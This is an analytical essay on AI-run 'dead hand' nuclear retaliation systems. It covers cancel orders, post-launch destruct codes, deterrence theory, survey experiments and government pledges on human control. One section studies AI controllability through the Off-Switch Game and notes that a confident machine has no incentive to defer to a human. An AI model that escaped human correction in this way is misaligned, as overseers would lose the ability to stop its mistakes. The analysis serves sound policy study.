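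*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is more hopeful. Let U be an action's value to the people a machine serves, and suppose the machine is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of zero. Letting a person who knows U decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], because she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. This is never less than either alternative, so a machine that is unsure whether U is positive or negative has a reason to leave the decision to her.

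The argument is sound, but its assumptions fail for a dead hand. It assumes that the person has better information than the machine, but in the fourth hour she may have only a radio and unconfirmed reports, while the machine has stored readings from a hundred sensors. It also assumes that she is the authorised person, not an impostor. And if the machine is certain that firing is right, it has no incentive to ask her, even though a confident mistake is the kind that most needs correcting.

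A rule for doubtful cancel orders has to balance the risk of overriding a genuine order against the risk of obeying a forgery. Let g be the probability that the order is genuine, C the harm of overriding a genuine one, and F the harm of failing to retaliate, as before. Obeying does less expected harm if g is greater than F ÷ (F + C). If overriding a genuine order is 1,000 times worse than failing to retaliate, the system should obey any message with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. That would strongly protect the country against its own errors, but an enemy could then stop the retaliation with a barely plausible forgery. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the system would often override a genuine order from a survivor with a weak signal and no codes.

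Good codes partly resolve the conflict between letting the owner stop the system and preventing the enemy from stopping it. If the owner has a secret, a working link and the freedom to use both, codes let her switch the system off while keeping the enemy out. That covers most false alarms in peacetime. Codes can't settle cases where a survivor with lawful authority has lost the secret, or where someone has been captured and still has it. In those cases, a design that is easier to correct is also easier for the enemy to stop.

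A state could avoid the conflict altogether by reversing the default, so that its retaliation system would stand down unless a living person kept renewing the order. American bombers in the Cold War followed a similar rule. They flew to "fail-safe" points near the edge of Soviet radar coverage and turned back unless they received an order to go on. A retaliation system with this rule would be much safer, but it would no longer be a dead hand, because it could not retaliate once everyone able to renew the order was dead.

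### From order to launch

Once the six hours have passed and the order has gone out, the cancel order has to reach the crews. An article in War on the Rocks describes American safeguards that focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president has given an order, and that are supposed to let a launch proceed after that. This may reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict. Blair says the command system was designed to "speedily enable, not block" the use of nuclear weapons, while Kimball describes Air Force rules that make it far easier for software to inhibit a launch than to enable one. A dead hand's mistaken order would carry the correct codes, so most of these safeguards would treat it like any valid order.

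Submarines allow the most time to cancel a launch. Blair estimates that they could begin firing about 15 minutes after a president's order, launching one missile every 15 seconds. A submarine with 20 missiles would need nearly five minutes to fire them all, so a cancellation might arrive after half of them had launched.

The crew might also hesitate. In the 1990s, a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over the main radio site for sending launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Blair recounts that the Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. Submarines that had received no earlier alert would surface to check that the order was valid. The Air Force did not make the same change for its silos, where missiles might be destroyed during a delay.

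This is a real safeguard for a president's order, but it is hard to apply to a dead hand because nobody with authority may be left to answer the submarine. If the machine answers, it will only confirm its own mistake. If the crew insists on hearing from a person, a decapitation strike will have blocked retaliation, the outcome the system exists to prevent. The check is also meant for orders that come as a surprise, but a president would probably arm the system in a crisis, when the submarines had already received an alert.

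Stopping a launch from a missile silo at this stage would take makeshift measures. On 10 January 1984, a guidance computer fault led operators to believe that a Minuteman III with three warheads was about to launch itself. Security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid, according to War on the Rocks. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk, but parking a truck there was an established procedure, so the Air Force had considered the possibility. Security forces could hardly do the same at 400 silos in five minutes.

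### After launch

Nobody can recall an American land-based or submarine-launched missile, or destroy it in flight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A land-based missile's rocket motors burn for about three minutes. The missile then coasts and releases its warhead in mid-course.

Bombers are different because their crews can turn back before releasing a bomb or cruise missile, which nobody can recall. Blair puts the flight from American bases to the edge of enemy territory at about eight hours. A dead hand that used only bombers would therefore more than double the time for correcting a mistake. The crew might also notice something the system had missed, such as that every city but one still has its lights on. But bombers are the weapons a dead hand could rely on least because, as Winnefeld points out, they are a small part of the American force and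 may not survive an attack or keep their communications.

Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile veers off course. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) proposed giving operational missiles a similar capability. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already promised something close to this in their 1971 Accidents Agreement, which requires a country whose weapon is involved in an accident to immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched Air Force and contractors' archives and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of how to destroy a missile or make it harmless after launch.

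In Frankel's plan, sensors detect a country's own launches and report them to a control centre, where people with launch authority decide whether the launch was legitimate. If it was not, satellites relay a destruct code to the missile. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough. The code would be a random number of 32 binary digits, which allows more than four billion combinations. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about one in 43 million.

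Convincing the target country that the warhead has been disabled is harder. Silently disarming it would be the cheapest method, but the target country could not see that it had worked and might retaliate anyway. A conventional explosion in space could be a trick that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore suggested detonating the warhead at very low yield near the top of its flight, where X-ray detectors on satellites could confirm its destruction. The proposal is ingenious but alarming, because a frightened government would have to accept a nuclear explosion in space as reassurance.

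The main objection to Frankel's proposal predates it. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command argued that any means of recall would let enemy agents "dud" the weapons, and his command refused to fit destruct devices to operational missiles, as *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) recounts from Eric Schlosser's history. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity and unreliability. A third objection is that a president who could abort missiles might launch them as a bluff. Frankel thought the history of the previous 40 years made that unrealistic, but no leader in those years could abort a missile, so that history is little evidence of what a leader with that ability would do.

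To guard against espionage, he proposes splitting each code between several centres and adding a second command, the disable code. Once the leaders had irreversibly decided to attack, they could send this code to turn off the destruct mechanism, and nobody could turn it back on remotely. Stolen destruct codes would then be useless to an enemy. This is probably the best published answer to Power. But somebody still has to decide when to give up the ability to correct a mistake, and a leader who sends the disable code because of a false alarm loses her last chance to stop the missiles.

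Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that the former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to fit self-destruct devices, as a cheaper protection against an unauthorised launch than missile defence. Allen, a retired general, and Levin, the head of a technology company, argue that modern encryption has made Power's fear outdated. They propose loading new abort codes immediately before launch and using a one-way radio link that could reach a missile for most of its flight. Hot gas around the warhead blocks radio during re-entry, leaving at best a few seconds of contact before detonation. Encryption has improved greatly, but a spy inside the command system, such as Cooke, would still be a danger.

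A destruct link would keep a dead hand's cancel order useful for perhaps 10 to 25 minutes after launch. That would help if a successor got through just after launch, but it would do little if nobody ever did. Frankel holds that whoever receives the power to launch a missile must also receive the power to destroy it, and here that is the machine. It would have to detect within 20 minutes an error it had missed for six hours.

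### After impact

Once the warheads land, a mistaken strike looks the same as a deliberate one to the country it hits. Any surviving government has seen real missiles and real explosions, and has every reason to fire back. The country that launched by mistake had lost one city and now stands to lose the rest, so a mistaken launch is worst for a country that had suffered little damage.

Whether a mistake becomes irreversible depends largely on the targets. Blair estimated in 2018 that American plans contained more than 900 aim-points in Russia, including about 200 connected with the leadership and about 100 in greater Moscow. Even an option that appeared to spare cities might not do so. According to Blair, Cold War planners assigned large numbers of weapons to targets in the suburbs, which took that choice away from the president without his knowledge. The same plans did let a president withhold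 attacks on enemy leaders and command posts as a separate group. A pre-approved response would need the same exemption to leave anyone able to agree to a ceasefire.

### When two systems meet

If Russia also had an armed dead hand with a six-hour delay, the mistaken American strike would trigger it. The strike would destroy Moscow six and a half hours after the accident, and the Russian system would correctly detect that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership was silent. Six hours later it would order retaliation, as designed, and Russian warheads would land in the United States about 13 hours after the accident. Any American survivors would then have excellent evidence of a Russian attack, even though the American system's mistake caused it.

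Midway through that sequence, an American survivor would have six hours to tell Russia that the strike was an error. The 1971 agreement requires immediate notification, and Frankel wanted every control centre to have direct links to the other country. But the Russian system would have to stand down because of a message from the country that had just destroyed Moscow. A deliberate attacker would send the same message, so a system built to ignore false claims of error would also ignore a true one.

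Russia's Perimeter system might leave less time, since no published account of it describes a delay before its crew may fire. The crew might refuse to fire, but the strike would be real and would look real to them.

Two systems also create two chances of error. If each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 500, and either error could lead both countries to fire. The errors might not be independent, since one explosion in space could damage both countries' sensors.

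### How many people would die?

Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war differ widely because researchers assume different wars and count different causes of death. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a conflict between NATO and Russia that began with tactical weapons and escalated. They estimated 34 million deaths and 57 million injuries within the first few hours, excluding later deaths from fallout and other causes.

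Famine after a nuclear war could kill many more people than the attacks themselves. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled crops, fishing and livestock after nuclear wars of several sizes. In their largest case, the United States and Russia use 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, directly killing about 360 million people. Burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight, and more than five billion people have no food by the end of the second year. In the smallest case, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each directly kill 27 million people, and 5 million tonnes of soot leave about 255 million without food. The hunger figures assume that international trade in food stops.

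The soot is the most disputed part. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause severe global cooling. Robock and others replied that the group had modelled a suburban area with too little to burn. The amount of cooling depends on how much fuel modern cities contain, how hot the fires become and how high the smoke rises, and nobody can test this with a full-scale experiment. The 1945 fires in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, two cities with many wooden buildings, are a poor guide to fires in hundreds of modern ones.

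The famine figures are therefore much less certain than the deaths from blast and fire, and they depend on the number of weapons. A mistaken strike with ten warheads that provoked no reply would be far smaller than the largest case, but the launching country controls only the first salvo. In the earlier calculation of when to fire, M stood for the harm of attacking a country that had done nothing. M has to include the harm from the other side's reply, and could plausibly range from hundreds of thousands of deaths to billions. Designers cannot choose a precise launch threshold when their estimate of M is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but the possible scale of the harm is a strong reason to set the threshold very high.

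### No second attempt

People usually make dangerous machines safer by studying their failures. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD was able to change its software and test messages because nobody had fired. If an automated retaliation system fires by mistake, there may be no engineers left to study the failure and no government left to order a better system.

States can learn from smaller failures. The Navy learned from an investigation, rather than an attack, that its radio site was vulnerable, and Kimball describes Air Force studies in which teams look for ways to cause an unauthorised launch. A state could test a dead hand in a similar way, with unannounced drills in which officials try to cancel retaliation despite damaged radios, missing codes or a rival giving contrary orders. Such drills would probably find many faults, but only the kinds that their designers had thought to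 include.

The system's builders would test it in pieces, as the Soviet launches of 1984 tested only the relaying of an order. Nobody can rehearse the whole sequence, in which an AI has to interpret a ruined capital, failing sensors and frightened successors. The first full test would therefore be the first real use, with live warheads.

A longer delay gives the survivors more time to find a fault that the drills missed. If they do not find it, or cannot get the system to accept their message, the system issues the same launch order after sixty hours as it would have after six.

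## Would such a system deter better, and will states build or renounce it?

A state would accept the risk of an irreversible mistake only if a dead hand made an attack on it less likely. The argument that a dead hand deters attacks dates from around 1960, and it applies much better to some threats than to others.

### A threat that carries itself out

The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a country can make an enemy believe a threat that would be disastrous to carry out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot plausibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, an accident becomes more likely, and the other climber may give in to avoid it. Another method is to give up the freedom to choose. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.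 If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, and the other driver must do so to avoid a crash.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this reasoning to its extreme in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer connected to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. The computer would set off the device if, for example, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did well on most of these criteria but was not controllable, because if deterrence failed even once, it would kill too many people, too automatically. A dead hand that fires ordinary missiles would kill fewer people than Kahn's machine, but it has the same problem of control.

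The modern version of the argument is that a computer wouldn't hold back because retaliation was pointless or suicidal, unless someone programmed it to. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expect an enemy to find an automated threat more believable than one that a frightened human has to carry out.

Automation adds most to threats that a sane leader would never carry out, and least to the threat of a second strike after a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons already seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory. Threats made for other purposes are harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would really "trade New York for Paris", and scholars have found little evidence that nuclear blackmail works.

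### What a delay does to the threat

The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is a convincing threat because nobody can stop it. If a delayed system accepts a cancel order, any survivor with a working code can call off the retaliation, and an attacker can hope that one will. A delayed system is therefore a much better answer to the fear that leaders will be dead than to the fear that they will refuse to retaliate.

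The delay also gives the enemy time to attack the system. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and deterrence, an attacker probably could not cut off a nuclear command system completely. It would be more realistic to paralyse decision-making for minutes or hours and use that time to hunt down the surviving weapons. A six-hour delay would give an attacker this time without the need to paralyse decision-making.

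Suppose immediate retaliation would work 90 per cent of the time, and each hour of waiting carries a 5 per cent chance that the attacker disables the system. The chance of retaliation falls to 66 per cent with a six-hour delay and 49 per cent with a twelve-hour delay. The threat deters if this chance is greater than G ÷ L, where G is what the attacker gains by striking instead of holding back, and L is the loss that retaliation would cause it. In calm times almost nothing is worth losing one's cities for, so G ÷ L is tiny and even 49 per cent is enough. But an attacker who expects to be hit anyway may believe that striking first would spare it a loss half as large as L. G ÷ L is then 50 per cent, so the threat no longer deters with a twelve-hour delay.

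An enemy can also bargain during the wait by offering a ceasefire or threatening to strike more cities. If it expects the survivors to limit or call off retaliation in response, it will have less to fear from attacking.

However, a dead hand deters only if a leader is willing to switch it on. A president might arm a system in only 30 per cent of serious crises if it fires at once, but in 80 per cent if it waits and can be cancelled. With the six-hour figures above, the chance that the machine would retaliate for an attack in a crisis rises from 27 to 53 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a weaker system can deter better than a stronger one if leaders are less afraid to arm it. An enemy that knows about the delayed system may also worry less that the president will fire on a false warning.

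This works only for deterring an attack. Someone using a dead hand for blackmail wants the enemy to fear an accident, as the climber does when he moves towards the edge. A long delay makes an accident less likely, which reduces the pressure. A state that announced an automated threat with a very short delay, or none, would probably intend to use it for coercion.

### The experiment with British MPs

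Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats on members of the British public and on members of parliament. In their scenario, it is 2030 and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

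Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

The second survey left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might allow a human override. The MPs read this milder wording, and because there were so few of them, each answered both versions, in random order.

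| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | About 39% either way |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
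| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported intervening, so automating the threat had some effect but was far from decisive.

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. In a sample of 117, nine percentage points is a net change of about ten people. If automation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 2 per cent of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The MPs also became more willing to back down without thinking a nuclear strike any more likely. This is odd because, according to the theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable.

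Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody can reason with, and preferred to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something so unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

Automating the threat seemed to cause little extra backlash against Russia. The public did not see Russia as more menacing or want more military spending than when Putin made the same threat but kept control himself. The earlier version of the paper did find such a backlash, but it compared the automated threat with a vaguer one that did not mention nuclear use. So most of the backlash seems to come from openly threatening nuclear war rather than from automating the threat.

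The experiment did not test a dead hand, let alone a delayed one. The computer in the scenario is meant to protect a conquest, and it fires while Putin is alive, in response to conventional weapons, and without waiting for anything to explode. Respondents were deciding whether to help an ally, not whether to launch a nuclear first strike. A closer test would ask people to play an attacker's advisers and vary the length of the delay and whether survivors could cancel the retaliation.

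### Bluffing about automation

A state could also claim to have an automated system without building one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that if such systems bring leverage, states have a reason to lie about having them, to get the benefit without the danger. Enemies would know this, and would also know that leaders dislike giving up control, so they would have reason to doubt the claim. The state could hardly prove it by publishing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in the code.

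Other evidence could make a state's claim to have such a system more believable. The state might stage a test, or its leader might stake his reputation on a public announcement. An enemy might also believe the claim more readily if the government was losing a war, or if it was led by an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. Intelligence agencies might find out whether the claim is true.

Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable chance that the system exists might be enough to make an enemy consider backing down. Their surveys support this only weakly, because every respondent in the automated group was told that intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. If people instead thought there was a one in four chance it was real, the 12.3-point effect on the public might shrink to about three points.

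A delayed dead hand would be especially hard to demonstrate, because a country that has one behaves no differently until a nuclear attack kills its leadership. American sensors recorded the Soviet test of 1984 but did not reveal its purpose. Successfully bluffing about having such a system is also dangerous, because the rival may respond by building a real one.

### Who would want one?

AI may make states more afraid of losing the ability to retaliate. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submerged submarines and mobile missile launchers, states would trust their second strike less and have more reason to attack first. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on AI and nuclear policy, told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried" about this, and that nobody could count on submarines staying hidden over the next five to ten years. In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi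 said he did not think submarines would become easy to find soon. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical still. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence.

Vulnerable submarines would be a poor reason to build a delayed dead hand. The system replaces leaders who have been killed, but it cannot fire missiles from a submarine that the enemy has sunk. A state that expected to lose its submarines would want to launch sooner, perhaps automatically, rather than wait six hours. If AI makes submarines easy to find, it will probably increase demand for fast automation and reduce demand for the slower, safer kind.

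A better reason to build one is that a state might fear AI-assisted hackers could cut its leaders off from its forces. A machine with its own sensors and transmitter would offer some protection, but the same hackers could attack the machine. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists sabotaging any automatic retaliation system in advance among the things an attacker would have to do.

Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and Schwartz and Horowitz think it might also appeal to governments that expect a rapid conventional defeat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that even a large American lead in AI would let the United States disarm China, which has its own AI industry, but considers smaller nuclear powers much more vulnerable. It suggests that a desperate state might set off a huge bomb on its own soil to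 spread radiation everywhere, which is close to what Kahn imagined.

McGuire argues that Russia has more reason to automate than the United States. In his view, Russia's leaders don't trust their own people to fire and have a less professional military, whereas American officers train extensively to carry out the president's orders and the command system has backups in case of decapitation. He may be overconfident about those backups, since Blair considered the American command system acutely vulnerable. Distrust also probably wasn't the whole reason for Perimeter, because that system leaves the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. But Russia already has a dead hand, so its leaders could add AI to it without taking the politically harder step of building one from nothing.

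### Will leaders give up the decision?

Singer thinks no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine. He argues that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would never surrender the most important decision of their lives. A democratic leader who proposed it could expect to lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

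This argument is persuasive about living leaders but much less so about a dead hand, which leaves the leader in full control until his death and takes authority only from his successors. An autocrat who fears his generals might even prefer a computer that cannot plot against him. The Chinese requests are fair evidence about ordinary military plans, but a government would be unlikely to publicly request a secret retaliation system.

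History gives some support to each side. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only one is known to have built a dead hand, and its high command reportedly rejected the fully automatic designs. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp find in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

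The United States, Britain, France and China seem unlikely to decide in the next few years to let AI order retaliation. More plausibly, a state that already has a crewed system might gradually add AI, first to interpret sensor data and then to recommend a response, until the crew has little to do except agree.

### What governments have promised

The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a pledge in 2021, defence officials found it weird because they could not see why anyone would hand the decision to AI.

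Britain and France adopted similar language in a paper they submitted with the United States to the United Nations in 2022. The three countries promised human control and involvement in all critical actions, but Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also found that an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained a similar promise, but that the final version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

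On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Vaddi would not call this an agreement, but he counts it as a win that the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

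American policy has not visibly changed under Donald Trump. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that no change was under consideration. Congress called for the same in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. But the military is adopting AI for the work around that decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

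Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. India's delegate said at the United Nations on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The positions of Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are less clear.

The United Nations has not produced binding rules on any kind of autonomous weapon. About 100 countries backed regulation at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The conference agreed only to more talks over the next two years. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian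 opposition. The talks were mainly about weapons such as armed drones, so even a binding agreement might not have covered a dead hand.

### What "human control" leaves open

None of these promises defines human control precisely enough to settle whether a dead hand would break the promise. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states lack a shared understanding of the basic terms. A human "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. A delayed dead hand that accepts a cancel order puts any survivors on the loop, but if nobody survives, no human is in or on the loop.

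A government could claim that its dead hand respected the Biden-Xi statement. A president would have chosen the responses and armed the system, so a human would have made "the decision to use nuclear weapons", though earlier and without seeing the evidence. Lowther and McGiffin already defend their design in roughly this way. The American wording of 2022 is harder to get around because it also covers actions that inform the decision, and working out whether an attack has happened is surely one of them. Vaddi says Congress has gone further by referring to positive human actions in executing a nuclear decision, which an unmanned system could not provide.

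The promise may not hold after the first nuclear explosion. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects that once they start flying, "all bets are off" and AI may make many decisions, possibly including launches. He nonetheless sees little benefit in a dead hand for the United States. A dead hand acts only after nuclear weapons have exploded, so a promise that covered only the initial decision would not restrain it.

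A human can also be in the loop without controlling much. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams asks what control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone appears to have the authority to order nuclear use. Keeping that person in control prevents a machine from starting a war but doesn't protect against a reckless leader.

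### Could anyone check?

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement among nuclear powers to prohibit automated launch, but admit that verifying it would be extremely hard or impossible. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update could turn a computer that advises an officer into one that replaces him. To show that it had not automated launch, a state would have to open its nuclear command system to the countries most interested in attacking it.

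Inspectors might be able to check something simpler than software, such as whether the launch transmitter works only when two people turn keys. But the state would still have to let foreigners near one of its most sensitive machines, and the inspection would not rule out a second transmitter elsewhere.

A ban would work better against blackmail than against secret deterrents. A state that wants to frighten its enemies with an automated threat has to tell them about it, which reveals that it has broken the ban. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest threatening economic sanctions in advance and requiring each country to write the ban into its own law. But a state that wants only to reassure its own leaders can keep its system secret, as the Soviet Union did, and might never face a penalty.

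The Soviet precedent also shows that a vague promise might change little. If the accounts of Perimeter's crew are right, Russia could promise human control without changing how the system works. The promise would still be worth having, because removing the crew would then be a clear breach.

### Other ways to meet the same need

A state that fears decapitation has several options that leave a person in charge. The table compares them with an AI-run system.

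| Option | When retaliation can still follow | Who can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed successors with stronger communications | At least one successor survives and gets through | The successor | Expensive, and an attack might still reach them all |
| Authority delegated to commanders | A commander survives with a link to the forces | The commander | Someone may launch without good reason |
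| Letters of last resort | A submarine survives at sea | The captain and crew | The captain may know very little |
| Decide under attack, without AI | The president gave the order before dying | The president or a successor, until the delay ends | Useless if the attack comes without warning |
| AI-run dead hand with a delay | The machine, its sensors and its links survive | Anyone with a valid cancel code | There may be no such person |

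Delegation has the longest record, and its danger is familiar. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Vipin Narang's warning that "rogue military officers could take matters into their own hands". The same risk may make the threat of retaliation more believable, which is why they treat delegation as closely related to automation. A commander, though, can at least look at the evidence and ask other people what they know.

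The British letters resemble a dead hand in that a prime minister chooses the response in advance, without knowing what the attack will be like, and is probably dead when the choice takes effect. But a captain has to open the letter and decide that the situation it was written for has arrived. He can wait for weeks, listen for radio broadcasts from home and change his mind. An attacker doesn't know what the letter says, so it cannot assume Britain won't retaliate. The method suits Britain because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. It would be much harder to use for missiles in silos.

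If one of these methods fails, another may still work. If the president has some warning, she can give a delayed order. If she dies before giving one, a successor can decide, and if no successor can get through, a submarine captain can open a letter. An AI-run system would add something only if all of these failed while its own sensors and links still worked, or if the state did not trust the people involved to fire. For a country with submarines at sea, the first case is probably too rare to justify the risk. In the second, the disagreement is over whether anyone should be able to refuse to fire, and better engineering would not resolve it.

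Schwartz and Horowitz call a stronger second-strike capability the surest way for a nuclear-armed state to avoid being trapped by an enemy's automated threats, and they expect it to reduce the temptation to automate. That seems right for states that would automate for defence, but it would not stop a government that wanted automation for blackmail. Strengthening a second-strike capability can also alarm a rival, who may see the new weapons as preparation for an attack. Improving communications and protecting the leader's successors are less likely to alarm a rival than adding missiles.

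Whatever option a state chooses, it can look for faults before a crisis exposes them. Williams describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. She argues that AI undermines some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems largely behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) urges all nuclear-armed countries to give their chains of command more time to assess a crisis before considering nuclear use.

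These alternatives are weakest for the countries most likely to want a dead hand. A state with a small arsenal, no missile submarines and a powerful neighbour cannot rely on a submarine captain to retaliate, and its leaders' successors may all live within reach of the same strike. It would have the strongest reason to automate, but probably also the fewest sensors, the least reliable communications and the shortest time to wait.
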